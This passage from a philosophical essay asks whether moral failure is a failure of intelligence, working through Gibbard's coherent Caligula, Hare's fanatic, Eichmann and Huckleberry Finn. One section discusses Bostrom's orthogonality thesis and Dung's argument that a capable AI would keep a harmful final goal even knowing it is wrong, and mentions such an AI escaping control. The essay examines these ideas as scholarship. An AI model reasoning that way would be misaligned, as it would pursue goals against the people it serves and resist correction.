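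More exactly, Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the motive to do it by sound deliberation from the motives he already has. Besides finding means, deliberation includes seeing how to fit several aims together, deciding which matters most, and imagining what it would be like to achieve one, which can create or destroy a desire. So on Williams's view, the estate owner can be wrong about his own reasons. If he loves his own son, or cares about being an honourable man, he may have a reason to keep the boy's family together that he hasn't noticed.

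In a later paper, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and sees nothing wrong with it. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her. He asks what it is, and nothing we mention connects with anything he cares about. Williams says that we can still call the man brutal, selfish or ungrateful, and wish that he were different, but we can't truthfully say that he has a reason to change. If we insist that he does, Williams argues, we accuse him of irrationality when our real complaint is about his character. Michael Smith, who expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires, would disagree.

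Korsgaard objected in 1986 that Williams's starting point supports less than he seems to draw from it. A Kantian can accept his requirement that a reason be something that could move a person who deliberated soundly, and add that sound deliberation always leads to respect for others, wherever it begins. The requirement doesn't rule this out, so Williams has to assume that deliberation lacks this power, or at least challenge the Kantian to show how the deliberation would go. The challenge is fair, given the trouble Kantians have with a slaveholder who uses descent to decide whom to respect, but it doesn't prove the Kantian wrong.

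### The coherent Caligula

Philosophers test these views with a villain whose cruelty can't be blamed on a mistake. The usual example is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, introduced in 1999, who wants above all to make others suffer. Sharon Street later counted him among her ideally coherent eccentrics. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) specifies that Caligula is coherent and well informed about everything except possibly morality. Hopster also makes him imaginative, so that his cruelty can't be explained by a failure to picture what his victims feel, since he pictures it very well and hurts them for that reason.

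Stipulating that Caligula makes no errors doesn't show that such a person could exist, just as stipulating a largest prime number doesn't show that there is one. But there is an argument that his preferences are at least as orderly as a good person's. Decision theorists represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. If a perfectly coherent and benevolent woman has the utility function *u*, we can give Caligula the function *v* = 1 − *u*. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of *v* for any plan is 1 minus the expected value of *u*. He therefore ranks all plans in the opposite order from hers, and his ranking contains a cycle only if hers does.

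Suppose a woman wants a starving town to be fed and a man wants it to starve. Both know that a relief convoy has an 80 per cent chance of getting through by the coast road and a 30 per cent chance by the mountain road. If each assigns 1 to the outcome they want and 0 to the other, the coast road scores .8 for her and .2 for him, and the mountain road scores .3 for her and .7 for him. She therefore sends the convoy along the coast and he sends it over the mountain, although both used the same facts and the same arithmetic.

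Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. It is an assumption about how an agent pursues its ends, not about what they are. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, similarly reports that someone whose choices satisfy the conditions of classical decision theory acts as if she were maximising value on some scale, but the conditions don't determine which scale.

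Ordinary decent people often fail these tests. Gibbard uses a puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser in which you are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. In one version the gun holds one bullet, and you can pay to remove it before you play. In the other it holds four, and you can pay to remove one of them. Most people would pay less in the second version, but according to orthodox decision theory they should pay more. Playing with four bullets gives the same chance of survival, one in three, as playing once with three bullets and then, if you live, once with two. Removing one of the four is equivalent to emptying the gun before that second round, and emptying a gun of two bullets is surely worth more than emptying it of one. Gibbard acknowledges that experts still argue about whether departing from orthodox theory here is irrational, but if it is, many kind people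 are less coherent than Caligula.

A Kantian would object that this sort of coherence is too weak a standard. Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats his own ends as worth pursuing is committed to valuing humanity in others. On her view, a coherent Caligula is impossible, because his attitudes must conflict somewhere even if his preferences don't. If her argument fails, he is possible, and philosophers have to decide what to say about him.

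### What realists and constructivists say about him

A realist says that Caligula is wrong because torture is bad whatever he thinks of it, and that he has either missed this fact or doesn't care about it. The description of Caligula allows for this because it gives him only the *non-moral* facts. Gibbard attributes the underlying idea to G. E. Moore, who argued a century earlier that two people could agree on everything empirical science can teach and still disagree about morality. The one who was wrong need not have missed a fact of nature, misunderstood a concept or made a logical error.

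The realist verdict that Caligula is mistaken matches what most people want to say, but the realist must then explain how anyone detects the moral fact he misses. Moore appealed to intuition. Gibbard finds nothing in a biological account of human beings that would give them a power to perceive moral facts outside nature. If such a power exists, it might be separate from the abilities that make people good at engineering or chess. So a realist can hold that Caligula is mistaken and still agree that he is as intelligent as anyone could be.

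Street's view, which she calls Humean constructivism, leads to the opposite conclusion. As Hopster explains it, a judgement about what I have reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from all my other evaluative judgements, together with the non-moral facts. I can easily get this wrong. Hopster describes three ways in which a woman called Laura could be mistaken, by her own standards, in ordering bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered, though she would care if she did. She may know this and disapprove of eating endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she looks at the menu. Or she may never have asked whether eating tuna is objectionable, because her parents often ate it, even though she values being the kind of person who asks.

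Caligula makes none of these mistakes. His judgement that he has reason to torture survives scrutiny from his standpoint, so the constructivist has to call it correct. She can add that everyone else has excellent reason to stop him, but many philosophers find this reply inadequate. Hopster quotes Michael Bratman's view that our ordinary thinking supports Gibbard, who denies that Caligula has any reason to torture, however wholeheartedly he favours it.

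Hopster tries to soften the result. He proposes that a moral judgement is objective to the extent that it follows from many standpoints, and human standpoints overlap a great deal because we share most of our evolutionary history. "Don't torture people for fun" might follow from almost all of them. He also questions whether ordinary intuitions are a good guide to creatures as odd as Caligula. In experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues, people became more relativist as they judged individuals whose ways of life were less like their own, the least similar being aliens. In the most extreme cases, Hopster would say that a coherent eccentric isn't a moral agent.

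That last suggestion seems to change only what we call Caligula. If he isn't a moral agent, he hasn't failed morally, any more than a shark has. He is then no longer a counterexample, but we haven't found any fault in his thinking. Hopster's point about overlap is more useful. It gives a constructivist good grounds to expect real slaveholders to resemble Laura more than Caligula, since most of them loved somebody and wanted to think of themselves as just.

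Gibbard's own solution is to treat judging what someone ought to do as a kind of planning, which can include plans for situations one will never be in, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March. Saying that Caligula has no reason to torture is then, roughly, planning not to torture if one were in his position, with his cruel desires. Caligula plans otherwise. Like everyone's, his planning rests on something he gives weight to without a further reason. He counts another person's agony in favour of an act, while we count it against. Gibbard calls such starting points "de facto" intuitions and distinguishes them from intuitions we ought to trust, so we can recognise that Caligula has these intuitions without accepting that they ought to be trusted.

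This lets Gibbard say sincerely that Caligula is wrong without positing any strange moral facts. But it gives him no argument that would persuade Caligula, and he doesn't claim to have one. He says his theory of moral concepts allows any coherent answer to the question of what is right, and he thinks a wide range of answers are coherent.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) applied this idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of more or less any intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) contrasts final goals, which are wanted for their own sake, with money, which people want for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and Dung describes it as the capacity to achieve arbitrary goals.

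This definition of intelligence is narrower than general intelligence as psychologists understand it, and much narrower than Aristotle's practical wisdom. But it doesn't quite make Bostrom's thesis true by definition. It doesn't mention goals, so it leaves open whether some goals make it impossible to become or remain intelligent. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for such cases. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. However, Bostrom saw no contradiction in an AI whose only aim was to make as many paperclips as possible.

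He also denied that the thesis depends on Hume. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, he said, an agent could be superb at instrumental reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

The thesis is that a combination is possible in principle, which is easily mistaken for the claim that it is likely. Tarsney gives two mathematical conditions that help to separate these claims, though he introduces them to represent our ignorance of an agent's goals. Both describe a random draw of an agent's utility function. The draw is "regular" if every range of possible utility functions has some chance, however small. It is "symmetric" if swapping the outcomes around does not change the probabilities.

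Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a town eats well, just gets by, or starves. Under a regular draw, some agents will rank starvation first, though perhaps very few. Under a symmetric draw, ignoring ties, a third of all agents will. The orthogonality thesis supports something like the regular draw, but not the symmetric one. Nobody believes that human values are distributed symmetrically, and the claim would need separate evidence for any other kind of agent. Tarsney interprets the thesis as the claim that training a system to be very capable doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is compatible with a strong tendency for capable systems to have such a goal.

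Moral failure can occur without a failure of intelligence if it is possible for a highly intelligent agent to hold even one repugnant principle. This is a much weaker thesis than Bostrom's, which covers every bizarre aim, including making paperclips.

### Could a clever agent rethink its goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attacked the orthogonality thesis in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that such a machine would escape our control assumes general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, while the claim that it might want something terrible assumes only skill at finding means to a goal. Müller and Cannon point out that humans can also ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A machine that surpassed us in general intelligence ought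 to be able to do this too, and one would expect it to recognize that it should not turn everyone into paperclips.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with all these abilities. The machine may know perfectly well which goals are morally adequate, and it may be able to examine its own goals in that light. What it usually lacks is any reason to change them. His argument goes roughly like this:

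1. Suppose an agent's only final goal is G, and G doesn't include being moral.
2. The agent will replace G only if doing so serves some goal it has.
3. Its only final goal is G, so replacing G would have to serve G.
4. In most situations an agent that stops wanting G will do less to bring G about.
5. So in most situations it has no reason to replace G, even if it knows that G is wrong.

Dung illustrates the fourth step with football. If my goal is for my team to win, losing that goal would make my team less likely to win, because I might join the other side. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that my team has a 60 per cent chance of winning if I play for it and a 45 per cent chance if I play against it. A friend then persuades me that the other team deserves to win, because it will spend the prize money on a school. I may agree completely. But if all I want is for my team to win, coming to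 want the other team to win could reduce the chance of that from 60 to 45 per cent.

Dung is right to say "most situations", because there are exceptions. I might want to win so badly that I miss every penalty. If caring less would steady my nerves and raise our chances to 65 per cent, my goal would give me a reason to weaken it. Somebody might also offer to bribe the referee on condition that I switched allegiance permanently. Such cases are possible but unusual, and nothing about them makes the new goal more likely to be moral.

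Müller and Cannon should resist the second step, which assumes that an agent revises its final goals only when the revision serves goals it already has. People often change in other ways. A man might lose interest in his stamp collection after his daughter is born. A slaveholder might read a pamphlet for amusement and come to care about the people it describes. Dung's argument shows that an agent devoted to G wouldn't *choose* to give G up, but it leaves open whether argument and experience could change G without the agent choosing it.

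Still, unchosen changes in values help Müller and Cannon's argument only if intelligence makes those changes tend to be moral improvements. The slaveholder could equally happen to read a pro-slavery pamphlet and come to care less.

The first step looks unrealistic too, since nobody has only one final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to a related argument, that intelligent machines would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. We therefore can't reliably predict what an agent will do from what would promote one of its goals.

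A second goal can make moral knowledge matter to an agent if that goal is to avoid doing wrong. Suppose the estate owner values the mill at 10, and selling the boy is a wrong of size 30. Let *w* be the weight he gives to not doing wrong, so that the sale is worth 10 − 30*w* to him. If *w* is .2, the sale is worth 4 and he sells. If *w* is .5, it is worth −5 and he keeps the boy. In either case he would choose differently if he misjudged the size of the wrong badly enough, so accurate moral knowledge is useful to him. But if *w* is zero, the sale is worth 10 whatever the size of the wrong, and no amount of moral knowledge would change his decision. Other goals, such as tending his garden or studying Latin, would not make that knowledge matter. So Dung's argument requires only that the agent give no weight to morality for its own sake, not that it have a single final goal.

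### If moral judgement necessarily motivates

Some philosophers think that *w* can't be zero for anyone who sincerely judges the sale to be wrong. Moral internalism, as used here, is the view that such a judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it. If moral realism is also true, this view seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because there would be moral facts, a very intelligent agent would discover them, and accepting them would motivate it to act on them. Dung considers this objection and rejects it.

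The objection needs two premises beyond realism and internalism. The first is that enough intelligence will reveal the moral facts. A realist can doubt this, especially one who thinks that we know those facts through a special sort of intuition. The second is that the motive supplied by a moral judgement will be strong enough to outweigh the others. Most internalists say only that a moral judgement motivates to some degree. That makes *w* greater than zero, but it could be .01, and the owner would then feel slightly reluctant but still sell the boy. To show that such an owner is impossible, internalists would have to claim that moral judgement overrides all other motives. Claims of that kind are hard to accept, because some smokers fully believe that they ought to quit and smoke anyway.

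Internalism can also count against the objection. If judging an act wrong requires some motive to avoid it, then learning to make moral judgements involves coming to care about something, and it is unclear why intelligence alone should bring that about. A machine could predict, for any act, whether a wise and humane person would condemn it and why, yet have no motive to avoid the acts that person would condemn. An internalist will say that the machine only knows what others call wrong and doesn't really judge the acts to be wrong, but it can plan equally well whether or not the internalist is right.

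A realist could answer that such a machine is ignorant of a whole class of facts, and that ignorance on this scale is an intellectual defect. This may be right, in which case Dung is wrong to allow a machine that truly *knows* its goal is evil and has no motivation to resist it. But the defect would be like the one that realists find in Caligula, and it need not affect the machine's ability to reason, learn and solve problems in other domains. The realist's answer would rule out a version of the thesis in which the agent has every kind of knowledge, including moral knowledge, and is unmoved. It would not rule out Bostrom's version, since he allowed for an agent that lacked the faculty for understanding moral facts.

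*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, supports the realist's doubt with Parfit's Tuesday man, whom Bostrom had used as an example. If the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, it seems that a mind far better than ours would recognize this and stop being indifferent. The essay aims to show only that people shouldn't take the thesis for granted, which seems fair. Anyone who is confident that the Tuesday man makes a mistake of reason has to explain why greater powers of reasoning wouldn't help him. Defining intelligence as skill with means doesn't explain this, because it only settles how the word is used.

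### Whether intelligence needs values to work

Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way Bostrom imagined, because intelligence can't function without values to guide it. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. Living things have them because they must keep themselves alive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, uses taste as a substitute for natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated it for eating poison. Organisms evolved layers of such preferences, which guide what they pursue, avoid and notice.

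Without these, Heylighen thinks, any intelligence would run into what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts bear on a decision. He gives the example of someone buying a product, who might care about criteria such as price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability. Even if each of 24 such criteria were simply met or unmet, there would be 2²⁴ combinations, nearly 17 million. Real situations involve far more variables, which interact, and no physical computer could work through all the combinations. He concludes that a machine couldn't calculate how to maximise a bare goal in the real world. Language models avoid the problem, he says, because they learn from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge, so he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them.

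This is a good objection to the picture of a superintelligence as a giant calculator with a goal typed into it. It also exposes a limit in the argument from reversed utility functions. That argument showed that Caligula's preferences are consistent, but an agent has to navigate the world as well as rank outcomes, and the argument did not show that anyone could build or raise a creature with those preferences.

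But the values that solve the frame problem, by determining what is relevant, needn't be moral ones. A burglar notices the dog, the loose window and the newspapers piling up on the step, and ignores details that don't matter to the burglary. Wolves evolved to spot which deer is limping without evolving any concern for the deer. To challenge the claim that intelligence and repugnant values *can* go together, Heylighen would have to show that every workable set of preferences includes some concern for others, and the frame problem doesn't show that.

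His argument bears much more on what is likely. If minds get their sense of what matters from the same source as their knowledge, their goals aren't random, and Tarsney's symmetric draw is a bad model of any mind raised among people or trained on their books. How far this holds for trained language models is an empirical question. It seems plainly true of humans, and it makes someone like Caligula very improbable. It does much less to make the estate owner improbable, because he too got his values along with his knowledge, from parents, tutors and books, and in his society they taught him that he could sell a child.

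## Whether a failure of imagination is a failure of intelligence

In one version of the estate owner story, the owner has decent principles but never thinks about what the sale does to the boy's mother. Most people would call this a failure of imagination. If imagination is part of general intelligence, the owner is less intelligent than his Latin and his draining of the marsh suggest, and this kind of moral failure is an intellectual one. If imagination is separate from general intelligence, a brilliant man could lack it and fail morally in this way.

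### Three things the owner could imagine

He could picture what someone else is going through, such as the mother's evening after the cart has gone. He could conceive of an alternative to current practice, such as an estate that pays wages. Or he could suppose something to work out what would follow, such as whether the mill would be ready by harvest if he sold the boy in March.

Supposing belongs to general intelligence on any reasonable definition. Gottfredson's includes planning and abstract thought, and the owner couldn't have planned his drainage without asking where the water would go if he cut the bank here or there. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that we get much of our ordinary knowledge this way. In his example, a walker in the mountains sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have ended up without the bush. She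 imagines it bouncing down into the lake. She may not be able to state any law of mechanics, but her experience of falling objects constrains what she imagines, so she can come to know that the rock would have reached the lake.

In *The Rational Imagination* (2005), the psychologist Ruth Byrne similarly argues that people imagine alternatives to what happened using the same mental processes they use to reason. Someone who hears "if Anna had caught the train, she would have been on time" keeps two possibilities in mind, one in which Anna caught the train and was on time, and the real one, in which she missed it and was late. Someone who hears "if Anna caught the train, she was on time" tends to think only of the first. Byrne uses this difference to explain why people who hear the "had caught" version more readily make the valid inference that Anna missed the train if she was late.

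If Williamson and Byrne are right, reasoning well about the world takes some imagination. But someone who is good at imagining how a rock will fall may still be bad at imagining what a mother feels. The walker has watched things fall all her life and loses nothing by getting the answer right, while the owner has never been owned and could lose a mill if he gets his right.

### Alternatives that don't come to mind

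Byrne also discusses which alternatives people tend to think of. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about a man who drove home by an unusual route and died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car. The experimenters asked how his family would complete the thought "if only...". Most readers who mentioned the route or the time of his departure changed the route. Others, who read that he took his usual route but left work early, tended to change the time. In both cases, people tended to replace the unusual detail with the normal one.

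This could make it hard to conceive of alternatives to an accepted practice. Selling a child is normal in the owner's district. If the mother fell ill with grief, his neighbours might say he should have waited until she was away, and it might not occur to them that nobody should be able to sell her son. The experiments weren't about slavery, so this is only a conjecture. But if it is right, a person can be good at imagining alternatives and still never imagine them for the practices that most need them.

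Shtulman's work on children suggests how people overcome failures of imagination. *Intelligence and Moral Development* reports his view that examples, principles and models expand children's imaginations in ethics, as they do in history, science and mathematics. Children have to learn that the way things are may not be how they ought to be, that a bad outcome doesn't always mean somebody did wrong, and that equal shares aren't always fair. He regards these distinctions as prerequisites for the more advanced principles of modern ethics.

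The review compares such principles with what doctors learn about medical tests. Suppose a disease affects 2 people in 10,000, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test will produce about 500 false alarms and 2 correct positives, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 in 250 chance of having the disease. (The review says 1 in 500, which seems to be a slip.) Many people think such a patient almost certainly has it. A clever person who has never learned to ask how common the disease is may not think of the healthy people at all. Similarly, an owner who has never learned to ask whether an arrangement is just may never think of abolishing it.

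On this account, imagining moral alternatives depends heavily on knowledge. Intelligence helps people learn a principle and see what follows from it, but usually someone has to teach them the principle. The account doesn't explain how some people worked out such principles for themselves. They may have needed unusual intelligence, or they may simply have been subjected to the practices those principles condemn.

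### Reading other people's minds

To picture the mother's evening, the owner needs cognitive empathy, which means knowing what another person thinks or feels. Psychologists distinguish this from affective empathy, which is being moved by what the other person feels. A person can have one without the other, as some psychopaths seem to. Researchers have good evidence on how closely one kind of cognitive empathy correlates with IQ.

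The evidence comes from Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people look at photographs showing only a pair of eyes and choose which of four words describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. Its designers found no significant correlation with IQ and suggested that the skill was independent of general intelligence. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining 77 results from 3,583 people, some healthy and some with conditions such as autism or schizophrenia. Many researchers had measured IQ without publishing its correlation with the Eyes test, so the team asked them for the figures, which makes it less likely that the combined result reflects selective reporting.

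The average correlation between IQ and scores on the Eyes test was .24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .19 to .29. IQ would therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 58 out of 100 people with above-average IQs would score above average on the Eyes test, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation was the same for verbal and non-verbal ability, although the team had expected it to be stronger for verbal ability.

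The true relationship may be stronger, because the Eyes test isn't very reliable and noise in a test weakens its correlations. The average correlation was .15 in studies that used the Wechsler tests, a standard family of IQ tests, and .32 in studies that used other IQ tests. Baker and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also cite an earlier review by Murphy and Hall, who combined 36 studies of how well people judge strangers from their faces, voices and movements, and found a correlation of .19 between this skill and intelligence.

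Besides reading eyes, the owner would also have to work out what a woman in the mother's position believes, hopes and dreads, which looks more like reasoning. *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions* compares the two skills in 81 adults. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test correlated at .39 with explaining what characters in short stories meant or intended, but at only .006 with the Eyes test. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures. Still, it would make sense if intelligence helped more when people have to infer a state of mind than when they can see it in someone's face.

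So intelligence helps people understand one another, but plenty of clever people are bad at it. These tests also measure what people can do when an experimenter asks them to try. An owner with an excellent score might never look at the mother's face, or might look only to judge whether she was about to make trouble.

### Sympathy and attention

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), made this sort of picturing the basis of morality. He says our senses never carry us beyond our own bodies, so even when our brother is on the rack, we can get an idea of what he suffers only by imagining ourselves in his place. If the estate owner can't or doesn't do this, he won't feel anything for the mother.

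On this view, we imagine how *we* would feel in the other person's situation. Adam Smith noticed that this can differ from what the other person feels. We feel wretched for a man who has lost his reason, for instance, although he may be laughing and singing. We can also feel less than the other person does. If the owner's mother sent him to boarding school at eight and he thinks it did him good, he may put himself in the boy's place and feel little.

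Adam Smith founded morality on imagination, but he thought that imagination needed correcting because sympathy was too weak to govern our conduct. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China, makes some melancholy remarks and goes back to his business. If the man expected to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep that night, but he will sleep soundly despite the deaths of a hundred million people he has never seen. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing them to save the finger. Smith attributes this horror to reason, principle and conscience, through which the man recognizes that he is only one among many and no better than anyone else.

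Iris Murdoch, a British philosopher and novelist, saw a different role for imagination. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother-in-law finds the young woman good-hearted but common, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. She always behaves perfectly towards her, so nobody else could detect the hostility. She then reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

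Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law has made moral progress without changing her conduct or principles. She calls what the woman does "attention", a term she took from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze at a particular person. Murdoch admits that some people would say the mother-in-law was deluding herself. A kind picture can be as false as a harsh one, so attention has to aim at accuracy as well as kindness.

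The mother-in-law was presumably as intelligent before she looked again as she was afterwards. Jealousy had kept her from seeing clearly, and she overcame it by wanting to be fair. If that is typical, many failures to see other people properly are failures of character that affect what a person notices. An IQ test wouldn't detect them, because its puzzles don't provoke feelings like jealousy.

### Hare's fanatic

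R. M. Hare made imagination a requirement of moral reasoning. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he describes a creditor who wonders whether he ought to have his debtor sent to prison, and who himself owes money to a third man. If the creditor judges that he ought to imprison his debtor, consistency requires him to judge that the third man ought to imprison him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, for Hare, sincerely agreeing that someone ought to do a thing means having an overriding desire that they do it. The creditor has no desire to go to prison, so he can't sincerely agree that the third man ought to imprison him.

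Most people who mistreat others aren't in danger of the same treatment. Hare answers that it doesn't matter whether the third man exists. The creditor must imagine being in his debtor's position, with the debtor's wishes, and give this imagined case the same weight as a real one. An owner who wants to sell the boy would have to be willing to be sold in the boy's position, and then to accept the sale from the mother's position, which few owners could honestly do.

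Hare (1963) saw that some people might fully imagine the suffering they would cause and still endorse it. *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book, discusses people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. Hare's main example is a Nazi who believes that all Jews should die. Suppose we show him convincing evidence that he and his wife are both children of Jewish parents. Hare thought most Nazis would then find reasons to reconsider. The true fanatic pictures the camp, the journey and his family's terror, and still says that he and his family should be sent there. He is consistent, he has his facts right, and his imagination hasn't failed. In 1963 Hare accepted that argument could not move such people, but he thought there were very few of them.

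In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to improve on his earlier argument by claiming that nobody fully knows what another person's suffering is like unless he acquires an equally strong wish not to suffer it himself if he were in that person's place. The fanatic therefore has to weigh his victims' wishes against his ideal as if they were all his own. Suppose that his wish for a country without Jews has a strength of 100, and that each of three victims wants to live with a strength of 60. The wishes against killing them add up to 180, so he must give up his ideal. With six million victims, his wish would need a strength of more than 360 million to prevail. Hare doubted that anybody wanted anything so much, but he accepted that his theory would favour a fanatic who did. Many critics think this concession refutes the theory, since it makes the wrongness of genocide depend on how badly the killers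 want it.

The argument also has a weaker step, the claim that fully understanding a wish means sharing it for one's own case. Before a party, a man gives his car keys to a friend and asks her not to return them if he is drunk. He knows exactly how much he will want them then, and he still wants her to refuse. Likewise, the fanatic can fully understand the wish to live that he would have if he were Jewish, and still want it overruled.

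If this is right, someone could imagine himself in everyone's position and still hold a monstrous principle. Unlike the coherent Caligula, the fanatic takes no pleasure in suffering and will accept it himself. Whether such people exist is a separate question. Hare's test about the Jewish parents would have exposed a great many ordinary Nazis, whose principles depended on never having to take the victims' place.

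### Arendt on Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, went on trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, reported on the trial and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She found him neither monstrous nor stupid, but she was struck that he spoke in clichés and seemed unable to think from anybody else's standpoint. He explained at length to his police interrogator, a Jew from Germany, why he had never got the promotion he thought he deserved in the SS, and seemed to expect sympathy.

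She also describes what Eichmann called a normal, human encounter at Auschwitz. Storfer, a Jewish official from Vienna whom Eichmann had worked with for years, had ended up in the camp and asked for his help. Eichmann told him he couldn't get him out, but arranged for him to have the light job of sweeping the gravel paths. Eichmann was delighted to have been able to do this for Storfer, who was dead six weeks later.

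In later essays, Arendt said that this kind of thoughtlessness isn't stupidity and that highly intelligent people can suffer from it. She would therefore count Eichmann's moral failure as a failure of thought but not of general intelligence.

Historians have since challenged Arendt's account of Eichmann. David Cesarani's biography, *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), points out that Arendt attended only part of the trial, and portrays Eichmann as an energetic official who came to believe the Nazi view that the Jews were a dangerous enemy. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), relied on Eichmann's writings in Argentina and on recordings of his 1957 conversations there with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS member. Eichmann said in them that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their statistician's list. Stangneth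 concludes that Eichmann played the dull bureaucrat in Jerusalem to save his life.

He may have exaggerated in Argentina too, where his listeners were fellow Nazis. But the committed Eichmann fits better with what he did in the war. When trains ran short in late 1944, he made tens of thousands of Jews walk from Budapest towards Austria. Earlier that year, he had reassured Jewish leaders there that nothing would happen to their community if they cooperated, while he was preparing to deport it. He needed a fair idea of what they feared and what they hoped to hear in order to lull them.

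Eichmann may still have been unable, as Arendt observed, to see how his complaint about promotion would sound to a Jewish policeman. But if Cesarani and Stangneth are right, that inability doesn't explain his crimes, because he ignored the Jews' standpoint on the grounds that it didn't matter under his principles. A better imagination might only have made him better at deceiving them.

### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

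*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines what happens when somebody with bad principles does feel for the victim. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near free territory, Jim says he will buy his wife and children, and will have the children stolen if their owner won't sell. Huck is shocked, because the owner has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two slave hunters then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

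Huck thinks he has done wrong out of weakness. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Miss Watson, who owns Jim, has done nothing to deserve the loss, and Huck knew Jim was running away and could have told somebody. Against these reasons Huck has only a sick feeling. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply, takes Bennett to imply that the victory of Huck's sympathy is also a victory of irrationality over reason. If so, greater skill in reasoning might not have helped Jim, because a cleverer boy with the same principles could have thought of more reasons to turn him in.

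Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having seen hundreds or a thousand corpses side by side and remained decent. He told his doctor that the killing would be a great burden to him. He also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to an inner division. Bennett concludes that Himmler had ordinary human sympathies but acted against them out of a sense of duty based on a bad morality.

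This is probably too generous to Himmler. Most of the evidence is his own description of himself, which made his work sound heroic. In the same speech, he said that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. But Bennett needs only the weaker claim that some of the killers pitied their victims and killed them anyway because they thought they ought to. Himmler evidently expected his audience to recognise that experience.

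Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies, though he doesn't think sympathy should always win. He cites Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Huck never revises his principles in this way. He decides to give up morality altogether and do whatever comes handiest, and Bennett attributes this to Huck's inability or unwillingness to think in the abstract.

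Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, replies that Huck's sympathies are not a reliable check on his principles, because his principles have shaped them. When Jim talks about his family, Huck feels sorry for their owner but expresses no sympathy for Jim's wife and children. Late in the novel, slave catchers lock Jim in a cabin, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a game based on adventure stories. The boys hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck raises practical objections but shows no concern for Jim, and he is pleased with how well the candlestick worked.

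The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck has come to see Jim as a person without reasoning his way to that conclusion. Clarke doubts this. Huck grew up believing that black people suffer less than white people when they lose their families, and he is surprised to hear Jim mourning for his. When Jim later gives up his chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be white inside, which lets him admire Jim while still accepting slavery. Clarke concludes that people need to deliberate consciously about their moral assumptions to overcome them. He notes that Huck is capable of some criticism, since Huck, like some other white people in Missouri, disapproves of splitting up slave families by sale.

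That disapproval would have been enough to condemn the estate owner's sale, but without further thought it leads only to a more considerate form of slavery.

### The imagination of the cruel

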